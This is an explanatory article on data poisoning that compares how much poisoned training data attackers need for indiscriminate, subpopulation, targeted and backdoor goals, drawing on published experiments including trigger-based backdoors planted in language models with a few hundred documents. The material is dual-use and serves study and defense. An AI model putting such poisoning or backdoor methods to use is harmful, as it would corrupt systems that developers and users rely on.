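# How the Cost of Data Poisoning Depends on the Attacker's Goal

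## What a poison budget is and what attackers want

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Poisoning happens during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises its input. Developers collect much of their training data from sources they do not control, such as web pages, user reports and incoming mail, so an outsider who can write to one of those sources can alter the training set.

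The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a filter that scores emails by the words in them, useless. One percent of a mailbox may be a few dozen emails, but 1% of a modern language model's training text is billions of words, which few attackers could write or place. Whether an attacker needs to control that much text depends on what he wants the model to do.

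### How inserted examples change a model

Take a filter that reads an email $x$ and returns a label $y$, either "spam" or "legitimate". The developer has a set $D$ of $n$ emails with their labels. The filter contains adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and the developer picks a loss $\ell$, a number that is small when the filter's answer fits the label and large when it does not. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

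$$\theta^*(D) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

In practice, the training program takes a small random batch of emails, computes the small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that batch fastest, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch.

Now an attacker slips in $m$ emails of his own, the poison set $D_p$. The developer cannot tell them apart and minimises the average over all $n+m$. With $p = m/(n+m)$ for the poison's share, the quantity that training minimises becomes

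$$(1-p)\cdot(\text{average loss on clean emails}) \;+\; p\cdot(\text{average loss on poison})$$

When $p$ is small, the clean emails have nearly all the weight in the training loss, so training will fit the poisoned emails only where doing so barely worsens the fit on the clean ones.

Suppose a toy spam filter scores each word by the share of emails containing it that are labeled spam. A word that occurs in 40 emails, all legitimate, scores zero. If an attacker gets 100 spam emails containing the word into the training set, its score rises to 100/140, or 71%. If the attacker does this for enough ordinary words, the filter starts to mistake ordinary mail for spam. This is roughly how the attack on SpamBayes worked.

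An attacker with more computing power can search for the best poison. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the search as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p} \; G(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \theta^*(D \cup D_p)$$

The inner level is the developer's ordinary training run, and $G$ measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. Solving this problem exactly for a neural network is usually impractical because each candidate poison set requires a new training run, so most published attacks rely on approximations. Attackers therefore need computing power as well as poisoned examples, and can sometimes use more of one to need less of the other. Carefully optimised poison tends to be more effective and harder to spot, while pasting a ready-made pattern into examples takes almost no computing.

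### The four goals

Only $G$ changes from one goal to the next. Here $f$ is the filter trained on clean data, $f'$ is the filter trained on clean data plus poison, and probabilities are over new emails from the same stream.

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to make the filter worse for everyone. It succeeds to the extent that the overall error rises:

$$\Pr[f'(x)\neq y] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y] \;\text{ is large}$$

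The filter misfiles so much mail that its owner turns it off.

A subpopulation attack spoils the filter for one naturally occurring group of emails, say all mail from one bank. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, mark the group with a function $F$ that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. Success takes two conditions:

$$\Pr[f'(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1] \;\text{ is large}$$

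$$\Pr[f'(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0] \;\approx\; 0$$

They call the first quantity target damage and the second collateral damage.

In a targeted attack the attacker picks one specific input $x_t$ in advance and wants one wrong answer $y_{adv}$ for it, leaving the rest of the filter's behaviour as it was:

$$f'(x_t) = y_{adv}$$

The input might be a rival's emailed bid that the attacker wants to keep from the buyer. The attacker does not alter that email when it arrives. Nelson and colleagues also built an attack of this sort, which kept specific messages from reaching their recipients.

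The fourth goal is a backdoor. The attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger $t$, which may be a pattern, a phrase or some other condition. With $x \oplus t$ for an email to which he has added the trigger, he wants

$$\Pr[f'(x\oplus t) = y_{adv}] \approx 1 \quad\text{while}\quad \Pr[f'(x)=y] \approx \Pr[f(x)=y]$$

The filter works normally for its owner but lets through any junk with the attacker's mark. The first probability is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The second, $\Pr[f'(x)=y]$, is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

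Three of these goals differ in how much of the mail stream they cover. According to Jagielski and colleagues, a subpopulation attack becomes indiscriminate if $F$ selects the whole stream and targeted if $F$ selects a single email. Backdoors don't fit on this scale, because the inputs they act on hardly exist until the attacker makes them. The formal difference is small. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses one risk formula for both indiscriminate attacks and backdoors, evaluated over ordinary inputs for the former and over inputs with the trigger added for the latter. The difference matters much more to the attacker, who has to act both when the developer collects the data and when the model is in use. According to NIST, backdoors are the only poisoning attacks with this requirement. In exchange, the attacker need not know beforehand which emails he will want to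 get through, whereas a targeted attacker must know his target before training starts.

Names for attackers' goals vary. NIST and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divide poisoning into attacks on availability and attacks on integrity. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, divides it into "untargeted" and "targeted" attacks. Two categories are enough for many purposes, but they combine spoiling a whole group with causing a single wrong answer, and the two may require different poison budgets.

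Attack success rates also need careful interpretation. A targeted attack on one email either works or fails, so researchers repeat it over many targets and report the share that worked. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) objects that this average hides how much the targets differ in difficulty. A rate of 50% could mean that the attack has an even chance of working on every email, or that it always works on half of them and never on the rest. The difference matters to an attacker who cares about one particular email.

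An attacker who poisons a language model aims for a wrong behaviour rather than a wrong label. One set of experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) planted a switch from English to German. Attack success rate was the share of outputs in which the model switched when the trigger was present, and clean accuracy was the share in which it did not switch when the trigger was absent. High clean accuracy shows that the backdoor stays hidden, but it doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at anything else.

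### What a budget consists of

The simplest part of a poison budget is the poison count $m$, the number of examples that the attacker inserts or alters. The poison rate $p$ is the poisoned share of all training examples or of all training tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model's text is cut). The denominator varies between papers. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, divide by the size of the clean set alone, which makes little difference at small rates. Jagielski and colleagues divide by the size of the group under attack, so 100 poisoned emails aimed at a group of 100 are a rate of 100% by their measure but about 0.1% of a training set of 100,000. Cinà and colleagues label an attack "small" in their tables if it poisons up to 10% of the training set.

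An attacker may add new examples or alter existing ones, and for alterations the size of each change also matters. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) therefore defines the budget with three numbers: how many examples change, how far each one's features may move (a bound $\epsilon$), and how far its label may move (a bound $\nu$). For images, a small $\epsilon$ keeps the change invisible to people. Lu and colleagues regard adding examples as more realistic, since altering data the developer already holds generally requires a break-in. The main exception is when owners alter their own data before release as a defense, so that nobody can train a useful model on it.

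A poison budget also includes control over labels. Dirty-label poison carries a wrong label, and in the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker changes only the label ($\epsilon = 0$). In clean-label poison, the attacker changes only the input ($\nu = 0$), so the labels look correct to a human reader. This suits cases where someone else does the labelling. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools assign the label. NIST adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poison. The attack on SpamBayes is arguably clean-label, since an email stuffed with ordinary words is still junk and a user who marks it as spam is labelling it correctly. The distinction nearly disappears for language models trained on raw text. These models learn to predict the next token, so the text serves as its own label and whoever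 writes the document controls both input and label.

The amount of poison an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, a black-box attacker knows almost none of this, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Attackers without access commonly train a substitute model on similar data, craft the poison against it and hope it also works on the real model. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the victim's data or parameters but has a separate sample from the same source and enough computing power to train a comparable model. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn the worst case, so poison counts from those experiments are best read as low estimates of what an ordinary outsider would need.

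Finally, attacks differ in the stage of training at which the poison enters. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns general patterns from a very large raw corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set chosen for a particular purpose. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (learning from scores on the model's own outputs) that turn a pretrained language model into an assistant or agent. To poison pretraining, an attacker needs only to publish text on the web, but the poisoned examples are mixed with billions of others, and the model then trains on much more clean data. Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and the people who assemble them inspect them more closely. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the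 feasibility of this less well.

An overparameterized model has more parameters than training examples and can usually fit every example, including those with wrong labels. One of the networks that Jagielski and colleagues attacked had 134 million parameters and 7,000 training images. The language models that Souly and colleagues studied had about 20 training tokens for each parameter, so by that count they are not overparameterized. An argument that assumes a model can memorise all its training data therefore needs further work before it applies to them.

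### Count against rate

The two main measures of a budget can give opposite impressions of the same attack. Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes with the same 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion, so the same documents are a much smaller share of the larger model's data. The last column of the table starts instead from a fixed rate of 0.1%, which Souly and colleagues cite as an assumption of earlier work on pretraining, and gives the number of documents of this length the attacker would need.

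| Training corpus | Rate of 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The fixed 250 documents make up a more than twenty times smaller share of the larger corpus, but they take no more work to produce. An attacker who must hold a constant rate needs more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, and if all attacks were like this, the size of modern training sets would be a fair protection. Even a small rate can be a large count, though. *SAGE* cites an estimate that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to. For LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, that is 40,000 examples.

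The definition of training does not determine whether to measure a poison budget as a rate or a count. The weighted average above supports using the rate, because the poison has weight $p$ in it. The toy spam filter supports using the count, because 100 junk emails raise the word's score to 71% whether the developer has ten thousand emails or ten million, as long as the word does not appear in the additional emails.

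Let $m^*(n)$ be the smallest number of poisoned examples that reaches a chosen level of success when the developer has $n$ clean examples. For each of the four goals, the question is how $m^*$ changes as $n$ grows. If $m^*$ grows in proportion to $n$, the attacker must poison a constant fraction of the dataset. If $m^*$ stays roughly flat, the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples at any dataset size, so larger datasets offer no protection. Intermediate cases are possible. NIST describes the poison needed for a subpopulation attack as proportional to the size of the group, which may or may not grow with the dataset.

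## Lowering accuracy across the board

Of the four goals, an indiscriminate attack needs the most poison because all the clean data counteracts it. To make a spam filter misfile ordinary mail, an attacker needs training to settle on parameters that also misfile many of the developer's own clean emails. Each clean email the filter gets wrong adds to the training loss, and the poison has to outweigh all of that added loss.

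### The averaging argument

A short inequality puts a ceiling on the damage. Let $L_c(\theta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ clean examples, $L_p(\theta)$ the average loss on the $m$ poisoned ones, and $r = m/n$ the amount of poison relative to the clean data. Training on the mixture minimises $L_c(\theta) + r L_p(\theta)$. Call the result $\theta'$, and let $\theta^*$ be the model that the developer would have got from clean data alone. Since $\theta'$ is the best model for the mixture, $\theta^*$ cannot do better on it:

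$$L_c(\theta') + r L_p(\theta') \;\le\; L_c(\theta^*) + r L_p(\theta^*)$$

Losses are never negative, so the second term on the left can go. If $B$ is the largest loss that the clean model gives to any one poisoned example, then

$$L_c(\theta') - L_c(\theta^*) \;\le\; rB$$

With $B = 10$, poison equal to 1% of the clean data can raise the average clean loss by at most 0.1. If the attacker has 250 examples and the developer has a million, the increase is at most 0.0025. To do the same damage to a dataset ten times larger, the attacker needs at least ten times the poison, so $m^*(n)$ grows at least in proportion to $n$.

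The inequality assumes that training finds the best parameters, and that there is enough clean data for the training loss to predict the loss on new inputs. It is also useful only if $B$ is limited, because averaging protects a model only when something limits each example's influence. If a model is just the average of 1,000 readings near zero, one false reading of a million moves it to about 1,000. Least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors, has the same weakness. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) prove that an attacker who can insert values of any size can steer least-squares regression to any chosen parameters, at any poison rate above zero.

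### Linear classifiers at a few percent poison

Developers can impose a limit by discarding extreme examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) examines how much damage the best possible attack could do despite this precaution. The paper studies support vector machines, linear classifiers that add up weighted features and sort inputs into two classes by the sign of the total. The developer discards any example too far from the average of its class, then trains on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the developer's algorithm, and can add examples but not change existing ones.

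The procedure repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to fit that example along with the clean data. The examples it collects form an actual attack. The same run also gives an upper limit on the loss that any attack on that dataset could cause, so if this attack comes close to the limit, no attacker could do much better.

The effect of poisoning on test error depended heavily on the dataset. In the first experiments, the outlier filter used the true class averages, so the attacker could not distort it. On MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), none of the attacks tested pushed test error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The researchers could certify, subject to their approximations, that no possible attack would push it above 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on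 Dogfish. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised test error from 12% to 23%.

Steinhardt and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the data. The two classes in MNIST-1-7 lie far apart, so a poisoned image that passes the filter has to sit close to its own class and cannot contradict the clean images by much. The classes in IMDB lie close together, and the reviews have a very large number of features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. This lets the attacker build reviews that look normal to the filter but still have a high loss. After filtering, $B$ in the inequality is therefore small for the digits but large for the reviews. A dataset can resist even a near-optimal attack because of how its classes are laid out.

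Real developers don't know the true class averages and must estimate them from data that already contains the poison. At up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify that the two image datasets were safe. At 30%, the poison shifted the estimated averages far enough to let more harmful poison through, and error on MNIST-1-7 reached 40%. The same three researchers later designed attacks to evade this kind of filtering. They report in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that three attacks evaded a broad range of filters and still raised test error significantly on IMDB and on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters. The filters limit the attacker's choice of examples, but they don't reliably stop an attacker from lowering accuracy on data of this sort.

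### Neural networks

Most early attacks worked on linear models or small subsets of a dataset. In 2022 Lu and colleagues attacked neural networks on the full training sets of MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes). Their white-box attacker trained a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones that kept their correct labels. The attacker adjusted this network based on the victim's error on separate images after the victim had trained on the poisoned data.

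The table compares their results with the IMDB result, all with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The third column shows the accuracy lost divided by three.

| Data and model | Accuracy before and after | Points lost per 1% of poison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, linear classifier with outlier filter | 88% → 77% | 3.7 | Steinhardt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (a deep image network) | 95.0% → 89.4% | 1.8 | Lu and colleagues |
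| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 69.4% → 65.2% | 1.4 | Lu and colleagues |
| MNIST, logistic regression (a linear model) | 92.4% → 89.6% | 0.9 | Lu and colleagues |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.0% → 96.5% | 0.5 | Lu and colleagues |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% → 98.0% | 0.4 | Lu and colleagues |

On MNIST, adding 3% poison lowers the victim's accuracy by less than 3 points. Lu and colleagues say they would have liked the drop to be far larger than the share of poison, which theory suggests is possible in simpler settings. Their attack also required a lot of computation, taking 75 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST and 162 hours, spread over eight graphics processors, for ResNet-18. It was still the strongest method in their comparison. An older method ran for 2,153 hours against the MNIST convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points.

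Mislabeled images are easy to make, but they barely lowered the neural networks' accuracy. At 3% poison, accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.45 percentage points. Even when Lu and colleagues added one mislabeled image for every clean one, the two neural networks on MNIST lost 0.1 and 0.07 points.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also mattered. Poison that Lu and colleagues crafted against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the three-layer network by only 0.12 points and the convolutional network by 0.27. Poison crafted against the convolutional network hurt all three models. An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of model may do much less damage than the table shows.

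The most direct evidence on cost comes from Lu and colleagues, who ran two older attacks on MNIST ones and sevens, increasing the number of training images while keeping the poison at 3%. The attacks grew weaker as the training set grew. Taken at face value, this means that $m^*$ grows faster than $n$. But both attacks build their poisoned points one at a time, and part of the decline may come from the difficulty of optimising more points rather than from the data. A stronger attack might stay equally effective at a constant poisoning rate, though nothing in the averaging argument allows it to do so with a constant number of poisoned points.

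### A minimum rate for a given bad model

Small drops in accuracy could mean that the attacks were poor or that the goal is hard. To find out which, Lu and colleagues compared poisoning with overwriting a model's parameters directly, which needs no training data. Poisoning at 3% changed the MNIST convolutional network's parameters by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Overwriting the parameters with a change of at most 50% lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. Much less accurate models therefore exist quite close to the original, but training on the poisoned data did not produce them.

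They then asked how much poison it takes to make training stop at one particular bad model $w$. Training stops where the gradient is zero. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, together with how steeply it rises. So the attacker needs poison whose pull exactly cancels the pull of the clean data:

$$g_c(w) + r\, g_p(w) = 0$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients on the clean and poisoned examples. For logistic regression the condition gives a simple number. Let an example's score $t$ be positive when the model classifies it correctly and negative when it does not, with a larger size for greater confidence. The part of its gradient that tells the model to scale all its weights up or down is

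$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

A positive value is a pull towards smaller weights and a negative value a pull towards larger ones. A clean example that the model gets confidently wrong, with $t=-5$, pulls towards smaller weights with a strength of nearly 5. To hold the weights where they are, the poison has to pull the other way, and the expression never falls below about $-0.28$, whatever the poisoned example looks like. If $c$ is the average clean pull towards smaller weights, the attacker needs

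$$r \;\ge\; \frac{c}{0.28}$$

If the bad model gets 10% of the clean examples wrong and every score is $+3$ or $-3$, then $c$ is about 0.16, and the attacker needs 57 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. With fewer, no poison can make training stop at that model.

This minimum applies to only one set of parameters, though, and other parameters can be just as inaccurate. Halving all the weights in the example leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the scores become $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ and $c$ becomes negative. Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach targets of this kind at any poisoning rate above zero, as long as nothing limits the size of the poisoned inputs. A few enormous inputs are enough, just as one false reading was enough to spoil the average. Real images have a fixed range of pixel values, and a developer can discard extreme inputs, so the attacker has less freedom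 in practice. The threshold is good evidence that a small amount of poison cannot produce some bad models, but it does not by itself determine how much poison a ten-point drop in accuracy requires.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on models ranging from logistic regression to deep image networks. They first made bad models by overwriting parameters, then designed poison to push training toward those models. This did more damage than earlier attacks, so poor optimisation accounted for part of the weak results of 2022. Their threshold applies to the developer's actual clean dataset, whereas learning theorists, who study a related problem called malicious noise, consider the worst possible data.

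### How language models degrade

Language models train on far more data than any of these classifiers, so the damage at very small poison rates matters most for them. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality declines as the poison rate rises. Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They report the relative increase on clean text:

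$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

They trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same design, number of training tokens and schedule. The poison consisted of short chat exchanges with a fixed trigger in the user's message and either random characters or French text in the reply. The researchers inserted it at random places among the clean documents and counted the rate in tokens. They tested the models on clean text without the trigger, and found that the damage roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $p$:

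$$\Delta \approx C\,p^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and both $a$ and $C$ changed with model size and over the course of training.

These runs measure how much backdoor-style poison lowers a model's ordinary quality. A model can learn to produce gibberish only when the trigger is present and leave its other behaviour mostly intact. An attacker who optimised for general damage might well do more harm at the same poisoning rate, so $C$ in particular should not be taken as a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

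#### Why smooth models give an exponent of 2

Halder and colleagues prove that under ordinary assumptions $a$ should be 2. The reason is visible in a model with one parameter. Near its best value $\theta_0$, the clean loss is shaped like the bottom of a bowl:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(\theta-\theta_0)^2$$

where $H$ measures how steeply the sides rise. The poison adds a small tilt of slope $g$ with weight $p$. To first order, the lowest point moves by $-pg/H$. Substituting this shift into the clean loss gives

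$$\Delta \approx \frac{p^2 g^2}{2H}$$

The clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small shift in the model's parameters raises it very little. Half the poison moves the model half as far and does a quarter of the damage. The general proof covers any number of parameters, as long as the losses are smooth enough to expand in whole powers of $p$ and the clean loss curves upward in every direction. If training stops before it reaches the minimum, a term proportional to $p$ appears and the exponent $a$ can be 1, but a fractional exponent must come from something else.

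#### Why heavy-tailed data gives a smaller one

Their proposed source is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry a large part of what there is to learn. Suppose the learner caps each example's influence at a level $\tau$. A low cap throws away what the rare clean examples teach, and a high cap lets each poisoned example pull harder. Let the error from lost clean signal shrink like $\tau^{-\beta}$ and the push from the poison grow like $p\,\tau^{\gamma}$. The two are equal when $\tau = p^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and each is then $p^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. The damage goes with the square of the error, as in the bowl, so

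$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

With thin tails, $\beta$ is very large and $a$ returns to 2. When $\beta = 3\gamma$, $a$ is 1.5, and when $\beta = \gamma$, $a$ is 1.

To check the mechanism, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified regression problem exactly and found that the exponent $a$ also depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. If there are many clean examples for every parameter, they dilute the poison everywhere, and $a$ is 1 for one choice of tail. If there are only a few for each parameter, a single poisoned example can dominate it, so the poison rate determines how many parameters have a large error, and $a$ drops to 0.5 for the same tail. Simulations matched both values.

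Nobody sets such a cap when training a language model. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has the same effect, because training moves so slowly along some directions in parameter space that it stops before finishing them. In a model of 168 million parameters, they found the large number of very slow directions that this explanation requires. They also predict that $a$ starts near 1, then rises towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger models and falls in smaller ones. They present the link between the solved problem and real language models as a hypothesis.

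#### What the exponent means at 1% and at 0.001%

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% poison rate raises perplexity by 2%. If the rate falls by a factor of 1,000, the exponent alone determines the factor by which that increase changes.

| Exponent $a$ | Increase at 1% poison | Increase at 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.000002% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 0.00006% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.06% |

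The 774-million-parameter model trained on 16.5 billion tokens, so 1% is 165 million tokens and 0.001% is 165,000. If the documents are as long as those Souly and colleagues used, that is about 98,000 documents and 98 documents. Even if damage falls at the slowest rate in the table, the smaller attack does about a thirtieth as much, which would be hard to notice. This is why a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model without making it visibly worse at anything else.

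The last column may be too optimistic about damage at small poisoning rates. Halder and colleagues warn that their fitted law may not hold at very small rates, where the regime with little clean data per parameter may apply and damage may fall more slowly. They leave that range to further experiments. Their largest model is also small by current standards, and the results do not extend simply to larger ones because $C$ and $a$ both rose with model size. A higher $C$ makes larger models more fragile, while a higher $a$ makes tiny amounts of poison less harmful to them. But in every version of the law the damage depends on the rate, so the amount of poison needed to do a given amount of harm still rises roughly with the size of the corpus.

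### Where the goal is still affordable

The number of poisoned examples required to lower accuracy grows with the amount of clean data, so an attacker needs few against a small dataset, such as the mailboxes that SpamBayes learned from. To match the 3% used in the classifier experiments, an attacker must add 30 examples to a dataset of 1,000 and 30 million to a dataset of one billion.

The number of false examples an attacker needs depends on the amount of data in the current training run, which can be much less than the developer has ever collected. If the owner of a fraud filter retrains it each week on the latest 5,000 reports, an attacker needs 150 false reports to reach 3%, however many millions of old reports are in the archive. He has to send that many every week, because each run starts from fresh data. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that systems trained on product reviews, user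 feedback or insurance claims constantly take in new data, and that an outsider may need only a user account to add to it.

Lowering accuracy also becomes easier when a few contributors supply much of the data. If ten suppliers each provide a tenth of a training set, an attacker who controls one of them can poison 10% of the data without adding any examples. The same can happen in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, if a few of them do most of the training.

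An attacker who can insert enough poisoned data to lower accuracy still has trouble hiding the result. Developers are most likely to check accuracy on ordinary inputs before release, and if they see it fall, they can keep the previous model in service while they look for the cause.

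## Spoiling a model for one group or one subject

An attacker who spoils a model for one small group can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If one bank's mail makes up 0.5% of the emails a spam filter handles, misfiling all of it lowers the filter's accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger, because the errors occur on natural inputs, such as emails from the bank or questions about a certain company.

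Spoiling a model for one group or subject may also take much less poison than an indiscriminate attack. All the clean data counteracts an indiscriminate attack, but perhaps only the clean examples from the group counteract an attack on that group. The amount of poison needed would then depend on the size of the group, and adding clean data about other things would not raise it. Experiments on classifiers support this explanation for some groups and some models. It is harder to test for language models, because nobody has counted the clean text about a given subject, and that text may not contradict the poison.

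### Choosing a group and sizing the poison

Jagielski and colleagues tested two ways of choosing a group to attack. In the first, the attacker selects examples by known attributes, such as everyone in a census dataset with the same education, race and gender. In the second, he trains his own model on data like the developer's, records the numbers that each example produces in one of the model's inner layers, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the examples into 100 groups with similar numbers. Clusters from the last layer of a small image network were the easiest to attack. The average damage to the five worst-hit groups was 32.7 points, compared with 18.7 points for clusters of the raw images.

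The attacker then takes examples of the chosen group from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. If the group has $s$ clean training examples, the poison count is

$$m = \alpha s$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the group has one mislabeled example for each clean one. Jagielski and colleagues measured damage only on group members that neither the attacker nor the developer had used.

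### Damage inside and outside the group

The table shows the average target damage to the five worst-hit groups, in percentage points, and the collateral damage outside them.

| Data and model | Average group size | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | Collateral at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network (VGG-16) | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
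| UTKFace (faces, by gender), VGG-16 | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB reviews, BERT (a language model) | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| Census incomes, small network | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

For the larger CIFAR-10 network, about 181 poisoned images among 25,000 (0.7%) raised a group's error by 61.6 points. The indiscriminate attack on a deep CIFAR-10 network used poison equal to 3% of the clean data and raised the network's error by 5.6 points.

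These figures cover the five worst-hit groups out of as many as 100, so they show what an attacker can do by choosing the most vulnerable groups. An attacker who cares about a particular group does less damage. On the census data at $\alpha=2$, the five worst-hit groups defined by attributes lost an average of 19.5 points of accuracy, compared with 36.7 for clusters. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

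The attack also causes errors outside the targeted group. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, a 61.6-point rise in errors on 0.7% of inputs lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, and the added errors on other inputs lower it by another 1.3. A developer who compares the new model closely with the old one might notice the drop, although it was small on the film reviews.

Knowledge of the model also mattered. Damage on CIFAR-10 fell to around 16 points when the attacker built the clusters with a different type of network from the developer's. Extra computation could replace some of the poison, but only for simple models. Jagielski and colleagues optimised the poisoned images against a face classifier in which the developer trained only the last layer. This raised average damage in ten groups from 8.4 to 38.6 points at $\alpha=1$, and each attack took 5.4 hours. On the full network, a faster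 version of the method did no better than plain label flipping, and the original was too slow to finish.

Existing defenses gave uneven protection. TRIM, for example, repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss and retrains. It removed all 48 points of damage to one group of faces, but damage to another rose from 24 points to 26. This can happen if, for example, a group has 20 clean examples and the attacker adds 30 mislabeled ones. The model then learns the wrong label for the group, so the clean examples have the highest loss and TRIM deletes them. Another defense found every poisoned face but discarded a quarter of the training set along with them, and the damage hardly changed. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking the model on a carefully labeled set of examples from many groups, but the developer has to know in advance which groups to include.

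### Why the cost differs between groups

The same relative amount of poison ruined the model for some groups and barely affected it for others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why, using support vector machines, the linear classifiers from the earlier work on outlier filters. For each group, they found the smallest number of poisoned examples with which they could make the classifier misjudge half the group, and divided it by the number of clean examples.

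They first attacked 12,317 groups in artificial datasets of points on a plane. Where the two classes overlapped, most groups took few poisoned points to attack. In one dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest group they illustrate took 70 poisoned points, or 3.5%. In one dataset where the classes lay far apart, the number needed ranged from about 5% to nearly 36% of the training set. Neither the size of the group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted how many poisoned points an attack needed. The best predictor was how much the average loss on all the clean data had to rise before the classifier got the group wrong.

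The averaging argument explains this result. Consider every model the developer's training could produce that misjudges the group, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest rise in average clean loss that any of them causes. A successful attack has to end at one of these models, so the clean loss must rise by at least $\Delta$. The earlier inequality limits that rise to $rB$, and since $r = m/n$,

$$\frac{m}{n} \ge \frac{\Delta}{B}$$

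A flexible model may be able to change its answers for the group and leave all others alone. Only the group's $s$ clean examples then add to the loss. If each adds $c$ on average, $\Delta$ is $cs/n$, and the condition becomes

$$m \ge \frac{c}{B}\, s$$

The size of the whole dataset cancels out, and the poison count grows with the group's size. But a linear classifier has a single straight boundary. An attacker who moves it across a group in the middle of the data must also move it across the group's neighbours, whose losses add to $\Delta$.

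Rose and colleagues illustrate this with two attacks on the same group. Their method, like that of Lu and colleagues, uses poisoned data to steer training toward a bad model chosen in advance. One attack needed only 87 poisoned points because its chosen model fitted the rest of the clean data well, while the other needed 647 because its model fitted the rest worse.

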